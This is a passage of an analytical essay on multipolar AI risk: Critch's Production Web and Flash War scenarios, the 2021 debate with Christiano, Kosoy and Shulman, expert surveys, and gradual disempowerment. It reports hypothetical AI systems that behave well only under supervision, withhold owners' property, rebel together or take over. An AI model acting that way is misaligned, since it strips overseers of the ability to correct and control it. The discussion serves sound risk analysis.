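Critch takes no position on how fast any of this could happen. Version 1d is the least agent-agnostic of the four because it depends so much on what particular DAOs do. These DAOs give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, and armed drones visit some national leaders who are deciding whether to give up their nuclear weapons. Versions 1a to 1c illustrate competitive pressure better because they need no such manoeuvres.

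### The Flash War

In Critch's other main story, two countries each use AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In version 1a, each country sets its system to respond to an apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In version 1b, each system reports to a team of people whose government has publicly instructed them to retaliate in the same way. One system malfunctions and misinforms its team, and everyone dies. Critch identifies the RAAP in both versions as the countries' practice of deterring major threats with major threats.

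The instructions are presumably public because a threat deters an enemy only if the enemy expects someone to carry it out. A government that lets its officers hesitate may fear looking weak, which gives it a reason to stop them from hesitating. Deterrence can therefore act as a control loop that pushes both countries back towards automatic retaliation.

But people in the loop do not always do what their instructions require. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and he was right. Critch's two versions end the same way because he has the people in version 1b obey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 10% chance of a serious false alarm. If machines always retaliate, the chance of war within fifty years is

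$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

If officers retaliate after only one false alarm in twenty, it is

$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%$$

Either arrangement could kill everyone, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to anyone living under one of them.

Critch adds that a slow war could also end in extinction, for example if both sides reluctantly kept building deadlier robots to hunt each other's citizens. He thinks extinction might be less likely in a slow war because peacemakers would have more time. He suggests that some AI researchers start with the fast stories, because machines make more of the decisions in them. A computer scientist can therefore describe exactly what happens, and then see what changes if people carry out some steps more slowly.

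### Four pressures and the web between them

Competition to produce drives the Production Web, and deterrence drives the Flash War. A commenter on Critch's post suggested two more pressures of the same kind. One is a preference for goals that are easy to measure. A company can calculate its profit every quarter but can't easily measure whether its products make people wiser or happier, so it may neglect those effects. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had already built a scenario around this idea in 2019. The other is that society strongly rewards people for building powerful systems but rewards them less for reflecting on how to use them. An engineer may become rich by releasing a popular product, but probably not by spending a year considering whether to release it.

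The commenter proposed treating these pressures as a web of causes, or "maybe a DAG", in which people could intervene at several points instead of searching for one true RAAP. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of causes whose arrows never form a loop. A web seems better because these causes probably do form loops. Competition leaves managers less time to reflect, so they rely on whatever numbers they already have. Relying on those numbers rewards production, which intensifies the competition. A DAG could show this loop only by repeating each cause for every year.

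The web of pressures can also make intervention harder. If a board automates because its rivals do and because its bonuses depend on quarterly profit, reducing one pressure may leave the other strong enough to produce the same result. People who want to intervene need to know how strong each pressure is and which ones can replace each other. The same commenter asked for a study of a single RAAP's causes and the evidence that it exists.

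Critch and Russell also describe a loop that needs none of these four pressures, because an algorithm's predictions help to make themselves true. The algorithm predicts whether someone will be arrested. Employers reject the people it flags, some of those people steal because they can't find work, and police use the algorithm to decide whom to investigate. The arrests then lead it to predict a higher risk of arrest for the same people.

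### Conceivable and likely

Critch writes that readers who can easily envision the Production Web probably find the market forces behind it fairly realistic. That may be so, but people can easily picture very unlikely events. Adding details makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told.

Telling several versions does help with one mistake. Someone who thinks the danger depends on managers losing their jobs before engineers can see from version 1b that it doesn't. But the versions that differ in this way still have the same final steps. Let $R_a$, $R_b$ and $R_c$ be three routes to a self-sufficient automated economy, and let $S$ be the event that people fail to stop or redirect that economy before it destroys them. Then

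$$P\big((R_a \cup R_b \cup R_c) \cap S\big) \le P(S)$$

If an automated economy were certain to arise and people had a 4% chance of failing to control it, the risk would be 4%, even if Critch thought of a hundred more routes. To learn about $S$, one would have to vary the end of the story, for example by asking what would have to go wrong if a large country ordered a shutdown in the third year, or if regulators insisted on readable accounts from the beginning. Version 1c partly does this by having governments demand reports, and the 2023 version by allowing for a shutdown.

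### Whether firms automate and people fail to stop them

The reviewer who objected that Critch assumes too much efficiency thought that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of the problem. Some of that work is arithmetic. Suppose that human-run and automated firms each have half of a market, and that the automated firms' sales grow faster by a factor of $1+g$ each year. After $t$ years the human-run firms' share is

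$$\frac{1}{1 + (1+g)^t}$$

With $g = 0.5$, they have less than 2% of the market after ten years. With $g = 0.1$ they have 28%, and with $g = 0.01$ they still have over 47%. Critch's scenario therefore requires a large or very long-lasting advantage. Loyal customers, patents, licences and subsidies can all reduce it. But automated firms' tendency to prefer each other would make $g$ grow over time, so a small initial advantage might be misleading. Evidence about what firms gain from automation today therefore helps only with the early part of the scenario.

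Another commenter objected that the slow stories require people to keep failing to coordinate for a long time, despite having the opportunity and good reasons to stop the companies. He could think of no exact historical precedent, and the closest he found were the response to covid, the approach to the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis. People don't have to be foolish for as long in the fast stories, because things go wrong suddenly. He concluded that a slower take-off would make multipolar catastrophes less likely, but would reduce the danger from a single AI system by more.

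Critch's stories give reasons for the delay. The companies enrich almost everyone before they harm anyone, and in version 1c a government could shut them down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them to survive. Critch and Russell point out that the fossil fuel industry, which people built, is now very hard to shut down or even regulate. This example shows that a harmful industry can resist control for decades, but not that people would tolerate one that was visibly using up their air and water, which is the stage at which the objection is most convincing. The reply has to be that the companies would already be too powerful to stop by then, so the delay that matters is the earlier one, while life is still improving.

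*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes later scenarios of gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The same criticism applies to the Production Web. A long computer chip shortage could interrupt it, for example, though companies might resume automating afterwards if the competitive pressure remained.

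### What researchers expect

Experts' estimates are a poor substitute for evidence about the final steps, but they do show whether people who study the subject find such scenarios plausible. In August 2020, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to take part, and 75 replied. They asked each to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was responsible:

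- one hostile AI system quickly takes over the world
- many AI systems seek influence and eventually remove people from power
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about
- AI makes a human war existential
- someone deliberately misuses AI

The median estimates for these five were all between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. But individuals disagreed greatly, and for every scenario at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

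The Production Web was not an option, since Critch published it seven months later. The scenario about easily measured goals is probably the closest. The war scenario only partly covers the Flash War, because the immediate cause in the war scenario is deliberate human action, whereas in version 1a of the Flash War a machine retaliates. The percentages are conditional on an existential catastrophe from AI, so someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, and a 12% chance that war would be its cause, puts the risk from such a war at only 1.2%.

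*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also defined a catastrophe unusually broadly. A discussion under its LessWrong version showed that the definition included a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. One of the survey's authors confirmed that they had intended this, admitted that they should have made it clearer, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

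AI Impacts, a research group, found that the median machine learning researcher put the risk of extinction from human-level AI at roughly 5–10%, but this estimate does not specify how extinction would happen. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent expressed a view close to Critch's. The respondent thought the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI instead of slow structural harms that accumulate.

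The most recent evidence on competition itself comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. With practical measures in place, the average fell to between 5% and 10%, so these experts do not seem to regard the pressure as unstoppable.

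Saeri and colleagues used "competitive dynamics" to mean a race between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The Production Web scenario also depends on competition among builders, banks and mines. A harm could count as "catastrophic" if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Critch and Russell mention that in 2010 trading algorithms from many companies wiped over a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. Financial losses can evidently far exceed the threshold without bringing humanity close to extinction.

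### Critch's later view

In the 2021 discussion of his post, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. Both estimates had fallen over the previous three years because computer scientists were discussing bad outcomes more openly and governments were pressing for regulation. Critch has since become much more pessimistic.

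By October 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he thought humanity had an 85% chance of dying out by 2050. Of this, 35 percentage points came from losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The other 50 came from what he calls "industrial dehumanization", in which people keep control at first but then gradually hand the economy over to machines. The two don't overlap, so if humanity survives the arrival of AGI, the chance that it later dies out in this way is

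$$\frac{0.50}{1 - 0.35} \approx 77\%$$

Critch links industrial dehumanization to the Production Web, but his reason for expecting it has changed. In 2021 he emphasised a pressure that would produce the same outcome even if nearly everyone disliked it. He now thinks 1–10% of people will knowingly tolerate machines replacing humanity, an attitude he calls "successionism", and that automation will make these people more powerful until they die out too. This explanation is less agent-agnostic, since replacing the successionists with people who want humanity to survive might change the outcome. It could still be partly agent-agnostic if competition rewards whoever is willing to automate furthest, because then it would hardly matter who the successionists are.

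His evidence that successionism exists comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. He estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction in pursuit of other goals. These conversations are a reason to take the attitude seriously, but his colleagues are not a representative sample, and what people say to a colleague may not predict what they would do with real power. One commenter replied that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On that view, the harder task is getting them to agree that extinction is coming and how to prevent it.

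Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, so that powerful businesses have a stake in keeping people alive. In the Effective Altruism Forum version, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he says that by about 2016 he had concluded multipolar risks would be especially neglected because they are hard to turn into concrete research problems. He worked on game theory and then on video game environments before choosing healthcare. According to Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch*, an undated first-person profile, he runs the company HealthcareAgents full time and spends about a day a week on research at the University of California, Berkeley. The company gathers patients' medical records, researches their questions and helps them prepare for appointments.

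Critch is in effect trying to start a protective process, in which businesses grow by helping people and then use their influence to preserve an economy that needs people. When a commenter asked how people could keep such influence without economic, political or military power, Critch agreed that they couldn't, and said they must keep some of that power to avoid extinction. For example, a healthcare company can defend its patients' interests only while those patients, or a government acting for them, can still pay.

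## Would well-aligned AI systems stop the process?

AI systems run every company in the Production Web, so one possible remedy is to build systems that do what their owners want. If this works, the process is not agent-agnostic in the way that matters most, because replacing badly aligned systems with well-aligned ones would change the outcome. Several AI researchers raised this in the spring of 2021 in the comments on Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. They thought good alignment would save humanity in most of his scenarios, while Critch thought competition would gradually erode the alignment.

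### Why a loyal company would let its owners die

Christiano asked why a company that served its shareholders would let them die. Such a company might look just like a member of the Production Web for years, because it would also automate its work, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as it could. But in Critch's story, the companies keep obtaining electricity and building factories while people run out of food and oxygen. A company that served its shareholders would put the same effort into getting them food and oxygen once they needed them, and Christiano wanted to know exactly what would stop it.

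He accepted that competition makes companies produce a lot and reinvest most of what they earn. But that does not determine how the proceeds are eventually used. A woman who saves for thirty years can still spend the money on her grandchildren. People who trade already face the same pressure, and in his view they mostly make things that people want. He also asked why a loyal automated chief executive would not tell the board where things were heading.

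Critch replied that by then the board would have given up the meetings at which it could hear this. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly, and the board corrects decisions it dislikes. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop cutting check-ins, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch cites antitrust law as one obstacle. He considers the result a bargaining failure, an outcome that all parties like less than an agreement they could have made. He conceded that he should have used the term more often in the original stories.

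Christiano thought this described a system that was misaligned from the start. In his view, an agent that takes your property, won't return it when you ask, and behaves well only under daily supervision is a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent. His use of the word "misaligned" is more convincing, since behaving well only when watched is more than a slight imperfection. But Critch's story doesn't depend on the word. It requires boards to buy such systems and then supervise them less and less, which a board might well do if the system performs well whenever anyone looks. Christiano expects something similar. He thinks people will be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that please the board and pass the best audits humans can follow, so commercial incentives may not lead to safe levels of alignment.

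Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by trapping customers who also own its shares. Someone who owns shares in two rivals gains little when one destroys the other. An AI system could faithfully raise the share price and still leave the shareholders worse off. Christiano's question assumes AI systems that serve shareholders' interests more fully than this, but even those systems would protect only the owners. People without shares would have to rely on wages, taxes or somebody's generosity.

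### Alignment as a matter of degree

Part of the disagreement came from the way Critch and Christiano used the word "aligned". Critch accused Christiano of treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He preferred to treat it as a quantity that researchers can increase but never make perfect, and he warned that a number very close to 1 can behave quite differently from 1. His example was 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times:

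$$0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}$$

One can read this as the chance that a million decisions are all safe if each is safe 99.99% of the time. On that reading, the calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that a single one is enough to ruin everything. Suppose that somebody checks the decisions and catches 999 of every 1,000 errors. The chance that no error gets through is then

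$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 90\%$$

So a great deal depends on whether anyone catches the errors, and in Critch's story the boards give up exactly this.

Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, and thought it too messy to describe with a single number. But he objected that the systems in the story could do something much better for their owners, know this, and don't care. An error rate doesn't capture that. A loyal system that made one mistake in 10,000 would report the mistakes it noticed and help fix them. Critch doubted that systems that start out nearly aligned would reliably become more aligned, especially when their owners are bargaining with other people.

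One commenter suspected that the two men were picturing different kinds of check-in. If a single team can complete one in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and a society with good institutions and not too much competition might stay safe through constant vigilance. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the misalignment is serious. Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish a failure story he had written some months earlier, which appeared in April 2021 as *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He called the two stories similar in many ways, but his is about what might happen if alignment turns out to be hard. The commenter read it as a case in which constant vigilance works for a while, then fails catastrophically.

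Christiano also noticed a tension in Critch's position. Critch had argued earlier that reliability is the main factor in decisions about whether to deploy a technology, which suggests that companies will solve the alignment problem for their own reasons. Yet the boards in his story choose less reliable systems because they are faster, and end up unable to collect profits from companies they own. Critch answered that companies want only enough reliability to keep or improve their position against rivals, which may be much less than humanity needs to survive alongside everyone's systems at once.

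This makes his position consistent. A manufacturer will fix a fault that would lose it customers next month, and may ignore one that would harm everybody in twenty years. But it also means the systems in his scenarios are well aligned only by commercial standards, so the scenarios don't show that better alignment would fail to stop the process.

### What human control costs

Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but he worried that organisations which ignored human values would pull ahead early on, before anyone reached an agreement to stop them. Christiano doubted that they could pull ahead fast enough. He gave the example of someone who saves 95% of his income in an economy where the average is 99%. He said this person's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

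Christiano did not show his working, and the answer depends on how saving turns into growth. Suppose that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, and that the saver is too small to affect the average. When the economy has grown by a factor of $G$, his wealth has grown by $G^{0.95/0.99}$, so his share has changed by a factor of

$$\frac{G^{0.95/0.99}}{G} \approx 10{,}000^{-0.04} \approx 0.69$$

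He keeps about 69% of his original share. If instead he uses up 5% of his wealth each time the economy doubles, while other people use up 1% of theirs, he keeps about 58%, which is closer to Christiano's figure. Either way he becomes thousands of times richer, and Christiano's conclusion that he loses share slowly still holds.

The same reasoning works for other handicaps. If something reduces a group's growth rate by a fraction $h$, its share changes by a factor of $G^{-h}$:

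| Reduction in growth rate | Share kept after 100-fold growth | After 10,000-fold growth | After 1,000,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (saving 95% instead of 99%) | 83% | 69% | 57% |
| 10% | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

The dispute therefore depends on how much human control slows a company's growth. A company that spends a little more than its rivals on keeping people alive and well belongs in the top row. If meetings with the board slow its growth by a tenth, it keeps 40% of its share by the time its rivals have grown 10,000-fold. If people have to approve so many deals that it grows half as fast as its rivals, it keeps 1%. Christiano was thinking mainly of what people consume, and Critch of how long they take to decide. Consumption probably slows growth only a little, but nobody in the discussion estimated the effect of waiting for people's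 decisions.

A shrinking share isn't always dangerous. If people's share of the economy fell to 1% of what it had been while the economy grew 10,000-fold, they would own 100 times as much as before, and could easily afford food if its price stayed the same. But land doesn't multiply as factories do, and rivals with nearly all the money might outbid people for it, or take it. Christiano thought this sort of competition would most obviously do harm through insecure property rights or war between blocs that save at different rates. He added that taxes normally transfer far more from high savers to low savers than a gap of this size would.

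Speed matters too, because a government needs time to change its tax laws. An economy that grows at 3% a year takes about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold. If it doubled every two years, it would take about 27 years, and if it doubled every month, about 13 months. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* calls it plausible that, at the limits of technology, mental labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks.

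It also gives a reason to doubt that the handicap would stay fixed. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, then whichever country starts out largest should eventually make up almost the whole world economy. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output, and that country A starts with an output of 1 and country B with 0.9. By the time A's output reaches 10,000, B's has reached only 9:

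$$\frac{1}{0.9} - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right) \approx \frac{1}{9}$$

B's share of their combined output has fallen from 47% to less than 0.1%. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* warns that the simple version of this argument is unrealistic in many respects, and its first objection is trade. But if an early lead helps even somewhat to produce a larger one, a handicap that looks harmless in the table could matter a great deal, and Critch's worry about the early years becomes more plausible.

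### Where the advantage would come from

Critch tried to explain the advantage with a story about two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares mainly about efficiency and power emerges within A. It changes A too subtly for the leaders of A and B to meet about it, and its fully automated companies make A more productive than B. B feels threatened and allows a similar subculture to grow. Throughout, the AI systems do what their users want. The users who care least about human survival gain power, but eventually they lose control too.

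Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would beat people who invest just as hard but want power for some later purpose. He agreed that a group might get ahead by using badly aligned AI that others refused to use, but in Critch's story the subculture's AI is aligned with it. He also agreed that spending money on people alive today would hold a group back, though only slightly. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and decision theory, suggested that groups whose members all share the same values may coordinate better, for example by sharing research freely instead of haggling over it.

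Critch took up this idea and suggested that the parts of each culture in charge of production would cooperate with each other so well that they overwhelmed the cultures they belonged to. Christiano asked for an example, and imagined that the United States and China each had a widget industry. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them for as much as it could get. Competition would therefore favour selling, which a firm loyal to its American owners should do anyway. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. They might, but loyal companies could make the same agreement, so it gives no special advantage to companies that have stopped caring about people.

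His remark that bargains over simple goals succeed more often than bargains over complicated ones is more promising. A mine and a steelworks can agree on a million tonnes of ore because both can weigh it, but they would find it much harder to agree on how much of a valley's character to preserve. After many such deals, production may get everything it needs at the expense of whatever is hard to put in a contract, even if everyone involved would have liked to protect it. Leisure, local customs or beautiful places could well suffer in this way. The remark is a weaker explanation of extinction, because inspectors can measure oxygen and clean water about as easily as ore.

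### Letting the AI systems arrange the cooperation

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, also thought that ordinary misalignment caused the disasters in Critch's stories. She reconstructed his argument for working on cooperation, starting from the premise that making an AI system safer makes it somewhat less capable. Competing companies therefore move towards less safe systems unless their systems can make deals to avoid this. Such systems also do better commercially, because both sides gain from the deals, so companies will want to use cooperative systems once researchers know how to build them.

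Kosoy saw merit in this but thought it overlooked an option, since a company that already has a capable and loyal AI system can ask it to design the cooperation. Another commenter similarly argued that each automated chief executive could see where the acceleration was leading, explain it to its board and begin to broker an agreement with other companies, many of which would be trying to do the same.

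Kosoy added that uncooperative systems would have a reason to turn themselves into cooperative ones if there was even a small chance that their rivals would too. To see when this works, let $p$ be the chance that a rival is willing to cooperate with any system that does likewise. Suppose that cooperation is worth £100 million and that redesigning a system for it costs £1 million. If the redesigned system can always recognise a genuine cooperator, the redesign pays whenever $p$ is above 1%. Now suppose that an uncooperative rival can pass for a cooperative one a tenth of the time, and that each deception costs the victim £200 million. The redesign pays only if

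$$100p > 1 + 0.1 \times 200 \times (1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is above 17.5%. A small chance is enough only if the systems can check each other. Critch recommended research on transparency, among other subjects, and loyal AI systems might need the results of such research before they could trust one another.

Kosoy acknowledged that aligning each system with its user would leave some problems unsolved. Systems with different users might interact wastefully, each overusing a shared resource. Aligned systems might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use. She suspected that no safe design could match every unsafe one, in which case aligned systems would need a significant head start.

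One commenter tried to construct a case in which two nearly aligned systems wreck the Earth. Each gives a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to its own control of resources, and they get locked into ruthless competition for resources. It is harder to make this work than it sounds. Suppose that $n$ such systems exist, and measure human welfare and each system's resources on scales from 0 to 1. A system that expands ruthlessly raises its own resources from 0 to 1 and lowers human welfare by $1/n$. By its own standards it gains 0.1 and loses $0.9/n$, so it expands only if

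$$0.1 > \frac{0.9}{n}$$

or in other words if there are more than nine systems. Two systems would both hold back, because each would lose 0.45 to gain 0.1. With 100 systems, each loses only 0.009 by expanding, so they all expand and human welfare falls to zero. Each then scores 0.1, when it could have scored 0.9 if they had all held back.

Perfectly loyal systems could end up in the same position if their owners are selfish enough. With 100 companies, each owner might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying in return for a fortune. If all 100 accept it, and the chances add up, they all die. The commenter who proposed the original example thought that capable systems would find a way out, because bargaining skill should improve along with other abilities, and a system that bargained badly would also be worse at acquiring resources. That seems right about skill, but an agreement among 100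 parties also needs someone to enforce it, and whether anyone can do so depends on more than the negotiators' skill.

### A few great powers with honest advisers

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that governments could provide the enforcement. His argument requires only that governments' AI advisers be loyal enough not to lie to them about an approaching extermination. Superintelligent advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that unregulated AI was likely to kill them along with everyone else. Within each country, the advisers would help detect and suppress any company, or company's AI, that tried to overthrow the government.

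In competition between countries, Shulman thought a handful of powers could force a slowdown. At the time, the economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion a year and China's produced over $14 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons. They are few enough to bargain with each other, and rich enough to spend heavily on safety and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman compared their position to governments avoiding nuclear war, rather than governments making sacrifices on climate change for other people's benefit. He thought this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the great powers before the great powers could stop them.

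Shulman's argument is the most convincing objection to the corporate scenarios, partly for the reason illustrated by the example with 100 systems. Each of a few great powers would bear a large share of any damage it did, and would know that its restraint made a difference. The argument also answers Critch's point about boards that cannot agree to slow down, because a government can order all of its companies to slow down at once.

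Leaders might still not act in time. In a later interview, Shulman said that European countries had haggled over the price of covid vaccines and lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He hoped that credible AI advisers would make such mistakes less common, since politicians could cite their advice to defend controversial decisions. This might work once the advisers had been right many times in public. Until then, voters who distrusted an AI system, or the company that built it, would probably not accept its advice as an excuse.

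Critch asked how confident Shulman was that American and Chinese culture would not race to the bottom in giving up control of their technology. He gave his own 2021 estimates of at least 10% for extinction by that route and about 3% for a takeover by a single power. Shulman also thought it quite possible that software from several companies or countries would rebel together, and that competition would explain why its makers had given it so much freedom. But he denied that this could easily happen if each system was reasonably well aligned. Critch's estimates could not have settled that disagreement, because the 10% also covers disasters with badly aligned AI and so does not measure the risk that would remain with good alignment.

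### A war that the advisers do not foresee

Another commenter offered Shulman a version of the Flash War in which the AI systems are mostly aligned and no leader knowingly takes an enormous risk. Two governments leave most military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are extremely good at making them. The systems make hasty commitments to retaliate. They tell their governments about the commitments and persuade them, in good faith, that this is the best policy and won't lead to an existential catastrophe. Something then triggers the commitments. Either the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that leaving it to the machines is still their best chance. The systems fight on until humanity is extinct or can't recover.

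Shulman found it implausible that governments would hand over so much, so irreversibly, to such incompetent systems. An AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should not be terrible at forecasting the consequences. Bargaining could still break down and destroy both sides, but on average this should not surprise governments, because their advisers would have given them realistic odds.

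The commenter was less sure, because a government that had seen its AI systems outperform people at many tasks might assume they were equally good at avoiding war. Under competitive pressure, it might also skip the tests that would have shown they were not. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, it might be because research on cooperation between AI systems had given them good simulations for testing and ways to see how the systems reason about each other.

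Forecasting nuclear war is hard to learn because there are few examples to practise on. An AI system could be superb at logistics and still misjudge how a frightened rival will respond. Even good forecasts might not be enough. Suppose an AI adviser correctly tells its government that a policy of automatic retaliation carries a 2% risk of annihilation each year. The government may accept that risk every year for the sake of deterrence, although the cumulative risk over 35 years is about 51%.

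Shulman conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks even with aligned AI advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Aligned AI therefore seems to offer less protection against the Flash War than against the Production Web, since a government can shut down a company that threatens its people but not a rival's missiles.

### Two failures that need each other

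Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that Critch and Christiano had described much the same catastrophe. Critch presents it as a failure of coordination and Christiano as a failure of intent alignment. In Shah's view both failures make the story much more plausible, and it would no longer be very plausible if people eliminated either of them or made it much less bad. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people fail to coordinate, and a 40% chance that alignment also fails if they do. The chance of both is

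$$0.5 \times 0.4 = 20\%$$

Halving either number would reduce the risk to 10%. On these assumptions, arguing about which failure is the real cause makes little sense, and people should work on whichever they can reduce more easily.

The two failures also affect each other. Shulman regards competitive pressure as the main reason anybody would give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, so better coordination would leave fewer such systems in dangerous positions. Critch acknowledged that boards would be less tempted to sacrifice alignment if it took fewer resources. He eventually summed up his view as "failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", which is much closer to his critics' position than his stories suggest.

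The remaining disagreement was mostly about what new researchers should work on. Critch expected large technology companies to keep trying to make their systems do what they want, and thought an additional researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries could reach agreements. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, that a field takes years to grow, and that AI might progress too fast for a field that started late to catch up. Critch said he wasn't asking anyone to leave alignment research, although one commenter pointed out that he had dismissed some of its branches more bluntly in an earlier post. Shah guessed that technical researchers would achieve more by working on intent alignment, but thought this mattered less than which subject a person found more interesting.

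The argument is still unsettled. In a more recent LessWrong discussion, someone asked what would happen if coalitions that protect human values consistently lost to coalitions that don't. A commenter gave a version of Kosoy's answer, citing the *AI 2027* forecast, in which American and Chinese superintelligences design a new AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between them. This answer depends on the commenter's assumption that people had already solved alignment. Two systems that cared nothing for people could also design a treaty enforcer and use it to divide the world between themselves.

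In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said he expects AI to take over by default, and gave humanity a 25–30% chance of a much better future. That future involves international agreements on AI development, hardware that lets countries verify them, and a democratic process for deciding what values superintelligent systems should have. He therefore calls for both cooperation and alignment, as Shah's analysis would suggest, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to give such systems the values people choose.

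The order of events therefore matters. Kosoy's and Shulman's arguments assume that companies and governments already have capable AI systems they can trust. Shulman himself thought the more important coordination problems come earlier, among the developers of those systems. If developers are too rushed to align their systems properly, competition could cause harm before there are any honest AI advisers to warn about it.

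## Gradual disempowerment: institutions that no longer need people

Kosoy and Shulman thought that people with loyal AI systems could use them to escape a dangerous competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is less hopeful. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the world without a sudden takeover, because the economy, culture and the state would gradually stop needing them.

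People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and also just by being necessary. A factory owner who needs workers has to pay them and keep them reasonably safe, whether or not she cares about them. If the workers who produce 80% of a country's output go on strike, the country nearly comes to a standstill and the government has to talk to them. If machines later take over nine-tenths of their work, the same strike stops only 8% of output and achieves much less, even though the workers still have the same legal right to strike.

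### The economy, culture and the state

People earn wages, and businesses decide what to produce based on how people spend them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace both workers and the people who make economic decisions, which would leave most people with little to sell. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* turns this part of the argument into a flowchart in which capable AI spreads widely, displaces people from paid jobs, and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. It classifies the risk as unintentional and looks for much of the remedy in how a society introduces AI and provides for its people. The flowchart doesn't include estimates of how likely these steps are.

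Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. A community that persuaded its members to stop growing food would soon die out, so ideas of that kind have rarely lasted. If machines grow the food and write most of the articles and films, an idea can do people great harm and still spread. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long and mostly critical response, accepts this point and describes it as one of the paper's best.

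A state has reasons to look after the people who pay its taxes, serve in its army and staff its offices. A president who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will obey, and some may refuse because they have relatives in the crowd. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, politicians still pass the laws, but AI systems advise them on what to pass, draft the text and explain what existing law means. An automated security service could put down a revolt without relying on soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the most extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm.

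### How a loss in one system spreads

A company that no longer employs many voters can still pay lobbyists, and it may ask for lower taxes on its machines. If it gets them, the government has less money for people without jobs, who then have less to spend on newspapers or political campaigns. One of the paper's co-authors worries most about a cultural version, in which people are persuaded that they should hand power to AI as quickly as possible.

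A toy model can show when such losses die out. Suppose that every point of influence people lose in one system costs them $k$ points in each of the other two, and that automation begins by costing them 10 points in the economy. If $k$ is below 0.5, their total loss across the three systems is

$$\frac{10}{1-2k}$$

With $k = 0.1$ they lose 12.5 points in all, and with $k = 0.4$ they lose 50. If $k$ is 0.5 or more, the losses continue until something outside the model stops them.

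But gains would spread by the same formula. A law that gave people 10 more points of influence over the economy would also strengthen their position in politics and culture. A critic of the paper asked why three systems that start out serving people shouldn't keep each other that way. Mutual reinforcement alone can't answer this, since it amplifies whatever happens first. The argument therefore relies heavily on the falling need for human labour to push all three systems in the same direction.

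### A safeguard that depends on people being human

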